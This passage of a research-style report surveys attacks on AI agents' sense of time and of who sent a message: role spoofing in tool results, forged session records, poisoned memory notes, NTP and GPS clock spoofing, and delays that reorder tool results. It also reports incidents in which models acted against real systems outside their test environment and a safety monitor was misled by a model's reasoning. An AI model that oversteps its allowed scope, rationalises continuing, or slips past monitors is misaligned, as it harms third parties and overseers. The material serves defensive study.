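Evidence that changed what the model said did not necessarily change what it did. When the researchers added realistic details, such as genuine certificate information, just before the model committed to the upload, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, the same as before. Its actions changed only when the researchers added a line to a tool result stating bluntly that the host was live on the public internet. The model then never continued with its original upload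 method, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

A second model, which Anthropic had not released, examined much more carefully whether the internet was real, spending roughly 50,000 tokens of reasoning on the question, but wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Separate copies of the model judged that 66% of its evidence pointed to the real internet, whereas the model itself had judged that 31% did. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack, but when Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

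Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It realised that its target was a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part. Adding a record showing that the business was years old did not change its behaviour, but a note from the operator forbidding access stopped it completely.

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude believed the systems it found were part of the simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it withdrew that account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

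What Mythos 5 believed is unclear. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described their question as private, and in 13% otherwise. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words found signs of "this is real" in 19% of the actions where Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulation, but these tools can invent explanations. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

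Anthropic did not find a single cause. It suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. Its newer models show less of the problem. In 60 stress tests scored from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 for biased reasoning, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2.

A model's mistake about its surroundings can also mislead software that supervises the model. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. It flagged about 50% when that reasoning was removed.

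### What signatures would have changed

A signed date might have helped Gemini, because any user could have made up screenshots like Karpathy's but couldn't have forged a time signed with a key that only Google held. However, a language model can't verify a signature by reading it. It has to run a program or rely on the harness, and either way the result comes back as more text in the context. A model that treats its whole environment as a simulation can dismiss that text too.

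The unreleased Claude model had signed evidence of this kind. It found that a certificate authority's certificate on its machine matched the real one's published fingerprint, a hash that identifies a certificate. That match alone proves little, because certificates are public and the builder of a replica could copy one. But the builder could not get new website certificates from that authority without the authority's cooperation or private key. According to Anthropic, the model had also seen genuine certificates from real internet providers but still concluded that it was in a replica.

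The line that stopped Mythos 5 was plain, unsigned text. An attacker who can write to a tool result could add a line with the opposite meaning, telling an agent on a live server that it is in a harmless test. A signature could help the harness decide which of these lines to pass on, but it would not help the models in Cheng and colleagues' study, which had accurate timestamps and seldom used them.

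In Anthropic's tests, signing the prompt would not have corrected the error, because the false statement that there was no internet access came from the real operator, who believed it. A valid signature would have given the model another reason to explain away what it saw. Testing the connection directly before the run would have been more useful, for example with a program that tried to reach an outside address from the test machine. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet beforehand among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

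## How can the sender or history of a message be forged?

A label such as "from the user" or "verified" reaches the model in the same text as the passage it describes, so anyone who can write the passage can put a false label inside it. For example, a web page can contain the words a harness uses to report a valid signature.

### Why models believe labels inside a message

Chat formats try to prevent forgery by separating messages with markers made of special tokens, which only the software assembling the context can insert. If a web page contains the characters of such a marker, the software converts them into ordinary text tokens, so the model's input differs from what a real marker would produce. A model could identify the author of any passage by finding the last real marker before it and reading the role name that follows. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding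 and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a network with only two layers could do this.

Models tend to use less reliable cues to identify the speaker. In ordinary training data, short requests usually come from users and structured data from tools, so a model can guess the speaker from the style, or from anything that resembles a marker. These shortcuts work unless someone deliberately exploits them. Ye and colleagues found that even a plain statement of who is speaking can change the role a model internally assigns to a passage.

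Edelman and colleagues planted text in tool results that imitated a user's message in both style and structure. Models refuse some requests whoever makes them, so the researchers also had the real user make each request, and calculated

relative success = share followed from the tool result ÷ share followed from the user.

In a simulated office, six models followed planted requests between 63% (Claude Opus 4.8) and 104% (Claude Opus 5) as often as they followed the user's. Opus 5 followed 29.7% of the planted requests and 28.6% of the user's, so it gave the two nearly equal authority. In a simpler test, where the planted requests were as innocent as the user's, they succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). The attacker could insert any characters, whereas some real tools would filter or alter them.

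Edelman and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to ignore misleading style and another on imitations of the model's own markers, but training against one kind of imitation did little against the other. A probe worked better. This small classifier uses the model's internal activity to estimate which role the model has assigned to each token. The software running the model has a record of each token's true role, so it can raise an alarm when the model treats part of a tool result as the user's words.

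### A sub-agent's report

Suppose the agent that has to renew the certificate starts a sub-agent to search the company's internal website for freeze notices. The harness puts a sender label above the sub-agent's report. If the report itself contains a second label naming the release manager, the text after that label looks like a separate message from the release manager. Even a sub-agent that isn't malicious could do this by copying the label from a page it read.

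Li and colleagues tested this in experiment E12, using the same three coding agents and container set-up as in their time tests. A script took the model's place and made the sub-agent write a false sender label into its report. The three harnesses treated the report differently:

| Tool | What the harness does to the report | Can the false label pass as real? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Indents every line and rewrites the false label | No |
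| Gemini CLI | Puts the whole report inside a JSON string | No |
| Codex CLI | Leaves the report unchanged below a plain-text label | Yes |

Li and colleagues examined only the label and did not measure whether it changed the model's output. E12 therefore shows that a false label reaches the main agent intact in Codex CLI, but not how often the agent would believe it. Edelman and colleagues' results suggest that it often would, although they tested imitations of the user rather than of another agent. The other two harnesses also leave the report's claims in place. A sentence stating that the release manager has lifted the freeze remains in the report whether the harness uses indentation or JSON.

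### False agent identities

Someone who controls the label can falsify it directly instead of imitating it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies orchestrators, which are agents that delegate work to other agents. Each orchestrator had four sub-agents, one of which had a private goal that made its advice unsafe. The harness displayed information about each sub-agent, such as whether it belonged to the same model family as the orchestrator, and in some tasks this information was false. The study covers 1,890 tasks and 27,826 valid runs, across 16 combinations of eight orchestrator models and three harnesses.

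In the main harness, reversing the family labels led the orchestrator to obtain the unsafe response in 74.6% of tasks, up from 25.9%. The effect on actions was smaller, with the unsafe response determining what the system did in 25.3% of tasks, up from 18.1%. In the paper's worked examples, the set of sub-agents changed along with the label, so the label may not account for the whole increase.

On Discord, a chat service, an impostor can also copy someone's display name, but the service assigns each account a fixed ID. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that checked this ID and refused an impostor who had taken its owner's name in a channel the agent already used. In a new channel, the agent accepted the same false name and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and hand over administrator access. This is a single case, but it shows the weakness of relying on the model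 to check the ID, which a harness could do every time.

Some systems identify an agent only by its place in the workflow. According to *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026), when an orchestrator retries a failed call, it treats whatever process answers in that place as the original agent. In 45 recorded runs, agents retried failed calls and nothing verified that the retry had reached the same endpoint. The recordings show that the check is missing, but they don't show an actual substitution, which would be stronger evidence.

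### A saved session

The saved transcript of Friday's conversation stores each message as a record that includes the sender's role. On Saturday, someone adds a record in the same format, with the user's role and a message saying the freeze is over. When the agent resumes on Sunday, the harness rebuilds the context from these records.

This forgery would fool even a model that reads every role marker correctly, because the harness itself puts genuine user markers around the false message. The model would therefore attribute the message to the administrator.

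In experiment E9, Li and colleagues added a forged record to a saved session, then resumed the session. Each of the three tools loaded the record into the model's input as a user message in all eight runs. When the record had the wrong format, each tool ignored it in all six runs. The tools therefore check a record's format but not its origin. The researchers' first attempt happened to use the wrong format, and they could easily have mistaken the result for protection against forgery.

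Ordinary software loads the transcript and normally does the same thing each time, so eight runs are more informative here than they would be for a model's decision. But E9 measured only whether the forged message arrived, so it does not show how often a model would obey it.

The attacker also needs write access to the user's files, which would allow plenty of other damage, so Li and colleagues do not consider the behaviour an exploit. But in the mode that skips approval prompts, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. Gemini CLI refused only because it filters a particular shell feature, and the file itself is unprotected. A malicious web page that misled an agent for a single step might therefore get it to leave a lasting message in the administrator's name.

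Resuming a session does not restore its permission mode, which limits what a forged message can do. If the administrator had let the agent skip approval prompts on Friday, the forged message would not restore that permission on Sunday.

### A note in long-term memory

Notes can carry false information into otherwise unrelated sessions. In experiment E5, a script made each of three tools write a note to a memory file. All three tools loaded the note as an instruction at the start of the next session, and a note in the user's general memory file appeared in every project. Deleting the file left a copy of the text in the session transcript.

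E5 also tested what happens when someone edits a note after the agent reads it but before the agent writes its own version. Only Claude Code's file-writing tool rejected the outdated version. A shell command overwrote the other person's edit in all three tools, so a correction to a false note could disappear. When a real model replaced the script, the agents preserved the edit in all 30 runs by rereading the file or appending to it.

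An attacker can plant a note without any access to these files. For example, while comparing certificate suppliers, the agent might read a web page that leads it to record that the administrator wants renewals done at once, even during a freeze. The note has no effect until a later request resembles it closely enough for the memory system to retrieve it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes how the agent then treats the note as trusted and follows it.

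Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured the stages separately. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(used | retrieved).

One study tested six models on 700 pairs, each combining a document, such as a news article, legal filing or code, with a false memory about the user. Another model had searched for wording that made assistants save the memories. In 200 of the pairs, the memory was meant to change an agent's later actions. When the models managed their own memory, they stored between 6.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 97% (GPT-5.4) of these 200 memories.

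Stored memories were retrieved in 94% to 98% of later tasks on a related subject, but in only 13% to 18% of unrelated tasks. When a memory was retrieved for a related task, the model acted on it 60% to 89% of the time. With a separate model choosing which memories to retrieve, the complete attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model. The 60% to 89% figure therefore describes only the last stage of the attack, not the risk from reading one malicious document.

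The low storage rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also less reassuring than it seems. Pulipaka and colleagues retried 25 attacks that had already worked, this time on the public Claude website, and 24 succeeded. This shows that the successful attacks were not limited to the test set-up, though it doesn't measure how often a new attack would work.

In one of the defences tested, the harness wrapped outside content in markers labelling it untrusted and told the model not to form memories from it. GPT-5.5's storage rate for the action memories fell from 91.5% to 2%, but GPT-5.4's fell only from 97% to 70%.

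An attack's success also depends on the design of the memory system. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems with the model GPT-5.6-Luna on 93 sequences of everyday tasks. The researchers added malicious text to one tool result in the first session. Depending on the system, memory stored at least part of the text in 61% to 99% of runs, and the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs. After another model refined the wording by trial and error, the agent did so in 30% to 71% of runs.

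Four of the five systems stored the unrefined text almost every time, but its later effects varied widely. In one inspected run, Graphiti had saved the malicious text word for word, but its search returned only extracted facts that omitted it. A large store of ordinary memories also weakened the attack. In tasks from several domains, after about 50 earlier conversations, the attack affected a later session in 13% to 45% of runs with four of the systems and in none with the fifth, Letta.

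False memories can also multiply, because an agent that acts on one may save a record of what it did that repeats the false instruction. When the agent retrieved unrefined malicious text, at least one of the retrieved entries was such a copy in 18% to 40% of cases, depending on the system. Deleting the original note would leave these copies in place. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries may also make an instruction look like an established rule.

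### Escaping and authentication

Escaping means rewriting a message's content so that no part of it can act as a label or boundary. Inside a JSON string, for example, a line break becomes a backslash followed by the letter n, so the content can't begin a new line and put a label there. A program can reverse the change exactly and will always keep the content separate from the label outside it.

A language model offers no such guarantee, because it doesn't run the text through a parser. Special tokens are already a form of escaping, since an imitated marker becomes ordinary text, but the models in Edelman and colleagues' tests still treated imitations as real. E12 doesn't show whether indentation or JSON would work better.

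Authentication establishes who wrote the content. The harness can check a MAC or signature, or it may not need to because it started the process that delivered the text. An authenticated message still needs escaping, since its author can write a false label inside it.

For a report from a sub-agent on the same machine, the main missing protection is escaping the report's text. The harness can identify which sub-agent delivered the report, so its label is reliable as long as nothing in the report can imitate it. Li and colleagues recommend putting the label in a channel that the report's author cannot write to. If another company runs the agent, the harness must also authenticate the sender. The review *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds that messages between agents typically lack this authentication.

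Authenticating an agent does not make its advice safe. Mao and colleagues gave one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, proof that the displayed identities were genuine. Its score for harmful outcomes rose from 17.6 to 24.1 in one harness, from 20.6 to 23.4 in another, and negligibly, from 16.7 to 16.9, in the third. They attribute this to the label becoming more credible. Hiding the identities improved most of their other measures, but the harm score still rose slightly in two of the three harnesses.

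Escaping would do nothing for the saved session, because the forged record is a complete record in the correct format. Authentication would expose it. The harness could compute a MAC for each record mᵢ that also covers the previous record's MAC:

tᵢ = MAC(k, tᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ),

where k is the secret key and ‖ joins the two values. Anyone who inserted, changed or removed a record in the middle would break the chain from that point on. Cutting records off the end would leave a shorter chain that still verifies, so the harness would have to keep the latest value somewhere else.

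The agent must also have no access to the key. Li and colleagues found that under all three tools, one process could read another's environment variables, where secret keys are often kept. An agent that obtained k could forge messages from the administrator and compute valid MACs for them.

Neither measure would fix the poisoned note. Escaping could stop it from imitating a user's message when it returns, and a MAC could reveal direct edits to the memory file. But in the attacks Pulipaka and Yang studied, the agent's own memory system wrote the false note, so the note would carry a valid MAC. The harness would need to record that the information came from a web page, keep that record when the memory system summarises or copies the note, and prevent such notes from authorising actions. Li and colleagues list recording where notes come from among the protections developers still have to build.

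## How are the clocks beneath an agent spoofed or jammed?

In Li and colleagues' tests, coding agents ignored a forged date in a note because they ran `date` and used the machine's clock. If that clock is wrong, an agent that relies on it will get the time wrong too. The harness may also copy the wrong time into the system prompt and message timestamps, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

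A computer measures time by counting the vibrations of a quartz crystal. Its operating system converts the count into a date, starting from a value that usually comes from the network, and keeps correcting the clock because the crystal's frequency varies with temperature. *SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025) reviews attacks on every part of this arrangement. Someone who can touch the machine can change the crystal's frequency with a laser, and software with administrator rights can set the clock to any value. In the certificate job, though, an attacker with that much access could change the web server directly. Attacks over the network or by radio need no access to the machine.

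### How a machine gets the time from a server

Most machines use the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which dates from 1985. According to *Quantum Protocols for Time Synchronisation and Distribution* (2026), it is typically accurate to between 1 and 10 milliseconds (ms) over the internet. A program on the machine, the NTP client, sends a request to a time server and receives a reply. Each exchange produces four times:

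- t1, when the request leaves, on the client's clock
- t2, when the request arrives, on the server's clock
- t3, when the reply leaves, on the server's clock
- t4, when the reply arrives, on the client's clock

From these the client computes how far the server's clock is ahead of its own, and how long the messages spent travelling:

offset = ((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2

round trip = (t4 − t1) − (t3 − t2)

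Suppose the server's clock is really ahead by θ, the request takes a seconds to arrive and the reply takes b seconds. Then t2 − t1 = θ + a and t3 − t4 = θ − b, so

computed offset = θ + (a − b)/2.

The calculated clock offset is correct only if both messages take equally long. The signs in the formula are easy to get wrong. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, a list of reported mistakes in internet standards, includes a proposal to reverse the last subtraction. A reviewer tested the proposal on two clocks that agree, with a delay of 50 ms in each direction. The standard formula correctly gives an offset of zero, while the proposed one gives 50 ms.

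Now suppose the client's clock is exactly right and each message needs 20 ms, but an attacker on the network holds the reply for 10 seconds. If the server answers at once, then in seconds t1 = 0, t2 = 0.02, t3 = 0.02 and t4 = 10.04. The client computes

offset = ((0.02 − 0) + (0.02 − 10.04)) / 2 = −5 seconds.

It would therefore set a correct clock back by five seconds, although nobody altered a packet. *Quantum Protocols for Time Synchronisation and Distribution* points out that authenticated NTP does not prevent this, because the delayed reply is genuine.

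The only sign of trouble is the round trip of 10.04 seconds. Neither a nor b can be negative, so a delay cannot shift the offset by more than half the round trip. A client that rejected every reply with a round trip above 100 ms would limit the error from delay to 50 ms.

Repeating the attack does not add to the error either. Once the clock is five seconds slow, the true offset is +5 seconds. Another ten-second delay contributes −5, so the client computes an offset of zero. To make the clock 45 hours wrong, the attacker would have to hold a message for 90 hours. Delaying NTP messages could put entries in an agent's log out of order, but it is not a practical way to convince the agent on Saturday that the change freeze has ended.

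### Forged replies

A clock is usually wrong by hours or days only if it is given a false time, which is easy to do over ordinary NTP because replies normally carry no signature. Malhotra, Cohen and colleagues (2017) described the best-known attacks in *Attacking the Network Time Protocol*, after they began reporting them to software makers in August 2015. An attacker between the client and server could shift the client's clock by hours or even years, especially while the client was starting up.

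Malhotra and colleagues also found attacks that work for someone who cannot see the traffic. NTP servers can send a message called a Kiss-o'-Death, which tells a client to make fewer requests. In older versions of ntpd, the protocol's reference software, anyone could forge this message. An attacker who sent a client a forged message in the name of each of its servers could stop it from updating its clock, which has the effect of jamming without needing a radio. Developers fixed that flaw in version 4.2.8p4. The researchers also described another way to get the same result, in which the attacker floods a server with requests in the client's name until the server sends the client a genuine Kiss-o'-Death.

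Their attack for shifting a clock without seeing the traffic was much harder to use. It replaced part of a fragmented reply, and it worked only if the server would split its replies into unusually small fragments. Jeitner, Shulman and Waidner (2020) reported in *The Impact of DNS Insecurity on Time* that 0.0008% of NTP servers were potentially vulnerable.

Jeitner and colleagues attacked the lookup that a client makes before it requests the time. A client usually finds its time server by name, using the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. They could redirect the client to their own time servers by planting a false entry in a DNS server's memory. They tried this only on domains they had set up for the purpose.

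The redirection also defeated Chronos, a client designed to withstand hostile servers. Chronos consults many servers and discards suspicious answers. Its designers calculated that, if most of the servers are honest, even an attacker on the network path would need 20 years to shift the client's clock by 100 ms. But if the directory lists only the attacker's servers, Chronos has no honest answers to compare, and its many lookups give the attacker more chances to plant the false entry. *A Secure Selection and Filtering Mechanism for the Network Time Protocol* (Rozen-Schiff, Dolev and colleagues, 2024) later presented the design under the name Khronos. The document is informational, so clients need not adopt the design.

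Signed DNS records would stop the redirection, but in 2020 Jeitner and colleagues found only one time service, Cloudflare's, that used them. Between 19% and 29% of clients, depending on the region, used a DNS server that checked the signatures.

### Hostile servers in the NTP Pool

An attacker can also run a public time server and wait for clients to connect. Many Linux systems get the time from the NTP Pool, a collection of volunteer-run servers. *Cleaning the NTP Pool* (2026) notes that joining requires only an email address. The pool directs clients to servers in or near their own country, and each volunteer chooses a weight that determines their server's share of the requests. If four servers have a weight of 25 and a fifth has 100, the fifth gets half of the traffic.

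*A Devil of a Time* (Perry, Rozen-Schiff and Schapira, 2021) warned that malicious servers could join the NTP pool and exploit it. *On Borrowed Time* (Beverly and Rye, 2026) used about nine months of data from the pool's website to show that ten or fewer malicious servers could capture most of the traffic in 90% of countries. It also found that only 19.7% of active servers were fully independent of the others, so a client that compares several pool servers may be comparing answers from one operator.

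An attacker who has captured clients' traffic must still get past the pool's monitors while giving those clients the wrong time. The monitors regularly check the time each server gives, and the pool stops recommending a server whose score is too low. *Cleaning the NTP Pool* deals with a different abuse, in which operators use their servers to collect clients' internet addresses and then scan those machines for weaknesses. The operators don't need to give a false time to do this.

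### Which machines accept a false time

How a redirected machine responds to false time depends on its NTP client. In *Are NTP clients always right?*, Konjerla, Moura and colleagues (2025) tested eight clients, including the defaults on macOS, Windows and Ubuntu Linux. The tests assumed an attacker had already redirected the machine. Each client first received the correct time from three servers, which then all switched to the same false time. The false time was off by 900 seconds, by one, two or three months, or by one or two years. A separate test on Windows used one week.

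| Client | Default on | Largest shift that worked | Time needed for that shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| timesyncd | Ubuntu before October 2025 | 2 years | 13 minutes |
| macOS client | macOS | 2 years | 2 hours |
| W32Time | Windows | 1 week | 36 hours |
| Chrony | Ubuntu from October 2025 | None | – |
| ntpd, NTPSec, NTPD-RS, OpenNTPD | None of the three systems | None | – |

The three vulnerable clients use a simplified form of NTP, whose specification doesn't require the safeguards of the full version. A full NTP client should refuse any correction above 1,000 seconds and compare several servers before it makes a large change. The five full clients resisted even the 900-second shift, which is below that limit. NTPD-RS crashed after about half an hour, which would leave the clock uncorrected. The runs lasted at least eight hours, so they don't rule out a slower attack. Konjerla and colleagues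 suspect that repeated smaller shifts could move the Windows clock further than a single shift.

Based on these results, an attacker who started at noon on Saturday would need only that afternoon to move the clock of a machine running macOS or timesyncd forward 45 hours, to the end of the freeze. The week-long shift on Windows took 36 hours. An attack of that length would finish around midnight on Sunday, nine hours before the freeze actually ends.

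Apple concluded that the behaviour was not a vulnerability and left it unchanged. The developers of timesyncd said they were adding support for authenticated NTP, which would stop forged replies but not false time from a hostile server operator. Ubuntu's switch to Chrony, with authentication on by default, is the largest improvement since the early attacks. It applies to releases from October 2025 onward, so machines on older releases may still use timesyncd.

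### Time from satellites

NTP servers form a hierarchy. Those at the top get the time from a reference such as an atomic clock or a satellite receiver, and pass it down. Someone who interferes with satellite signals could therefore affect the clock of a machine that has no satellite receiver.

Each satellite of the Global Positioning System (GPS) carries an atomic clock and broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver compares the moment each signal arrives with the moment it was sent. Multiplying the difference by the speed of light c gives an apparent distance dᵢ to satellite i. But the receiver's own clock is ahead or behind by an unknown amount e, which makes every apparent distance wrong by the same c × e:

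dᵢ = (true distance to satellite i) + c × e.

The true distances depend on the three coordinates of the receiver's position. With e, that makes four unknowns, so signals from four satellites are enough to find both the position and the correct time.

Signals from GPS and other global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) are very weak when they reach the ground, so a jammer transmitting on the same frequencies can stop a receiver from picking out the satellites. The receiver then has to rely on its own oscillator, the component that drives its clock. *An Inspection Game for Monitor Design Against GNSS Timing Attacks* (Provan and Zhu, 2026) gives typical frequency errors for three kinds of oscillator. At those rates, an inexpensive temperature-compensated crystal would drift by about 28 ms a day, a crystal in a small oven by 0.28 ms, and a rubidium clock by about 3 microseconds. Jamming can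 cause serious trouble for equipment that needs microsecond accuracy, but with jamming alone, even the cheapest of these oscillators would take thousands of years to drift by a full day.

A spoofer transmits imitation satellite signals that are stronger than the real ones, and the receiver computes a false position, a false time or both. Nasrullah and Anwar describe an attack in which the spoofer records genuine signals and retransmits them late, which requires only one antenna. An attacker who can reach the receiver can also unplug its antenna and connect a cheap signal generator.

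### Why a slow drift is harder to notice

A program can easily detect a sudden jump, such as the satellite time changing by a second when the local oscillator shows no such change. A small, steady error is harder to detect because it looks like the ordinary drift that the receiver corrects. *Breaking Precision Time* (2025) describes this kind of attack on the Precision Time Protocol, a more accurate relative of NTP for local networks. An attacker who already controls the machine adds an error that grows a little at each update. Each step is too small to trigger an alarm, and the synchronisation software keeps following the false time.

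An attacker who wants to go undetected has to move a clock slowly, by at most 20 microseconds per second in Provan and Zhu's model. At that rate, it takes 28 seconds to reach an error of 0.56 ms, which could matter a great deal to a power station, but more than 250 years to reach 45 hours. To change the date on which an agent acts, an attacker therefore needs a jump or a series of large steps, and the obvious defence is the client's limit on corrections.

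### How much interference there was in 2026

On the evening of 9 November 2026, aircraft over the North Sea and the surrounding countries lost satellite navigation for about 20 minutes. The tracking site GPSwise found about 50 affected aircraft over the Netherlands, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). UA.News' *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) reports that the data analyst John Wiseman at first counted about 80 over a wider area that included Belgium, eastern England and north-western Germany. Hexbird, the group Wiseman runs, later put the number at about 140, with around 40 in or near British-controlled airspace, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘First Time This Far West’* (2026), which cites The Telegraph.

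Dutch air traffic control confirmed that seven aircraft had problems on their way to Schiphol airport and considered jamming the likely cause. All seven landed safely. A Russian convoy with a naval escort was nearby, and a former naval intelligence officer blamed the escort. Hexbird's analysis did not identify the convoy as the source or rule it out.

Interference around the Persian Gulf affected far more vehicles. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the shipping intelligence firm Windward counted more than 1,100 ships with disrupted navigation on 28 February, the day the war with Iran began. Some ships appeared to be at airports or a nuclear power plant. Another firm, Lloyd's List Intelligence, logged 1,735 incidents on 655 vessels between then and 3 March, most lasting three to four hours.

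These figures all describe disrupted navigation, so they provide very little evidence about clocks. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a spoofer can move a ship's apparent position that far by changing signal arrival times by roughly a millisecond. A ship that appears to be in the desert may still have the right time to within a fraction of a second. Satellite signals also include the date, which a spoofer could falsify, but the figures don't record whether anyone did.

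The two problems are connected because equipment on land uses the same signals for timing. Undark's *GPS Is Vulnerable. New Technology May Be Required* (2025) lists the electricity grid, mobile phone networks and banking among the systems that depend on these signals. After the North Sea incident, Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation said Britain was lucky that the jammer was far enough offshore not to disrupt its phone networks and digital radio.

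### Power grids

Power grids show how a tiny clock error can have physical consequences. The voltage on a grid rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second. Operators measure where it is in this cycle with phasor measurement units, which take their time from satellites. If a unit's clock is wrong by e seconds on a grid with frequency f, the angle it reports is wrong by

360° × f × e.

At 50 Hz, an error of 1 ms shifts the angle by 18°.

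Provan and Zhu study a generator that has separated from the grid and will later reconnect. A controller compares measurements from both sides of the open switch to keep the generator in step with the grid. If the two clocks disagree by 0.56 ms, the controller holds the generator 10° out of step while its instruments show perfect agreement. Provan and Zhu take 10° as the limit for closing the switch, and closing it beyond the limit can cause a damaging surge.

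Operators can periodically check the clocks against an independent source, but an attack can still succeed if it finishes between two checks. During that time, a drifting clock on the grid side looks like a small change in the grid's frequency, and one on the generator's side looks like a change in load. Provan and Zhu prove that the strength of the evidence for an attack depends on the least unusual combination of normal events that would produce the same measurements. If a slightly heavy load would produce them, the operator has almost no evidence of an attack.

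The paper uses this result to choose how often to check the clocks and where to put the better oscillator. In its case study, combining the evidence from all the monitors allowed up to 8.4 times as long between checks as judging each monitor separately did. These results come from a mathematical model, though the paper cites earlier work that demonstrated spoofing against real measurement units.

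Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Time Integrity in Energy IoT Against Clock Drift and Y2K38 Failures*, trained a neural network to recognise clock errors by comparing many devices on a grid. It found 92% of the disturbances, and 94% of its alarms were correct. The researchers had added simulated disturbances to the devices' data, so an attacker who adapts to the detector might evade it more often. Some of the simulated errors can occur without an attacker, such as the one due in January 2038, when devices that count seconds since 1970 in a signed 32-bit number will exceed its maximum value and their dates will jump back to 1901.

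### Drones, robots and AI agents

Robots and self-driving cars combine data from several sensors and use timestamps to match the readings. Nasrullah and Anwar describe an attack that gives each sensor of a self-driving car a different clock. A car at 30 metres per second travels three metres in a tenth of a second, so a timing error of a tenth of a second between the camera and another sensor could make one obstacle appear in two places. The attacker would need administrator rights on the car's computer but no knowledge of its AI model.

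Attacks on drones mostly concern position. Hunt explains that armed forces jam and spoof satellite signals to throw drones and missiles off course. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of AI systems with physical bodies, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that GPS spoofing can corrupt a machine's estimate of its position and lead to unsafe movement or a collision. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) include timing among the traditional weaknesses of such machines. They argue that small errors can grow as a robot repeatedly perceives, decides and acts. A small mismatch between sensor clocks would then be more dangerous than it looks.

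None of these works documents an attack on a language-model agent through its machine's clock, over NTP or by satellite. Li and colleagues left the machines' clocks correct. The attack is plausible because Konjerla and colleagues could shift the default clock of three operating systems, but this is an inference from separate experiments.

A false clock would also affect everything else on the machine, which might expose the attack or stop the agent altogether. Malhotra and colleagues list how much clock error various systems tolerate. Kerberos, a login system common in company networks, accepts only a few minutes, and Amazon's storage service accepts 15 minutes. After a shift of 45 hours, an agent would probably find that some of its logins failed. Clock errors caused similar failures by accident in November 2012, when two of the US Navy's public time servers went back about 12 years and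 login servers, telephone exchanges and routers failed in many places.

Most website certificates would remain valid if the clock shifted by 45 hours, so the agent could still reach its model and many of its tools. A jump of two years would put the clock past the expiry date of nearly all certificates, including the one the harness checks when connecting to a model provider over the internet. The attacker would then be more likely to disconnect the agent than to mislead it.

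## What can an attacker do by delaying, replaying or blocking genuine messages?

An attacker who can't forge a signature may still control when a signed message arrives. Someone who runs a proxy, a message queue or part of the network between an agent and its tools can delay, repeat, reorder or drop messages. The messages that get through are unaltered, so their signatures verify. Attackers use the same methods against the machine's clock when they delay time packets or jam satellite signals, but the methods also work on freeze notices, prices, approvals and anything else an agent relies on.

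### Changing only the order of tool results

Agents often call several tools at once and read the results as they come in. Vashagh (2026), in *ChronosAttack*, tested whether an attacker could change an agent's decision by delaying one of these results by a fraction of a second. If result i would normally arrive at time tᵢ, the attacker can change its arrival time to

tᵢ′ = tᵢ + δᵢ, with 0 ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε,

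where ε is the longest delay the attacker can impose. The attacker can't speed up, alter, add, duplicate or remove a result.

The agent had to choose a cloud-backup provider in one task and a shipping partner in the other. In each, it received three tool results and picked one of three candidates, and the attacker wanted a particular candidate to win. The backup results normally arrived in the order reliability, risk, cost, and a 136-millisecond (ms) delay moved reliability to the end. In the shipping task, a 66 ms delay swapped the delivery and claims results. The prompt included instructions to weigh all the evidence together and ignore the order of arrival. The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's candidate in 30 runs.

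| Model | Backup, normal order | Backup, attacked | Shipping, normal order | Shipping, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 83% | 10% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7% | 13% | 13% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 7% | 100% | 80% |

Vashagh had picked the two attack orders using GPT-5.6 Sol, and they worked best on that model. They had the opposite of the intended effect on Gemini. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses could therefore push it away from the result they want, but one who can experiment on a copy of the agent might find an order that works on it.

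Small differences in the table mean little, because results vary between sets of runs. With the normal order, DeepSeek chose the attacker's shipping partner in 13% of the runs in the table but in 33% of 15 further runs. The changes for GPT-5.6 Sol are far too large for this variation to explain. The study measured only whether the choice changed, not whether the new choice was worse.

The effect also appeared when Claude received all three backup results in a single input rather than one at a time. It chose the attacker's candidate in all ten runs with the attacked order and in none of the ten with the normal order.

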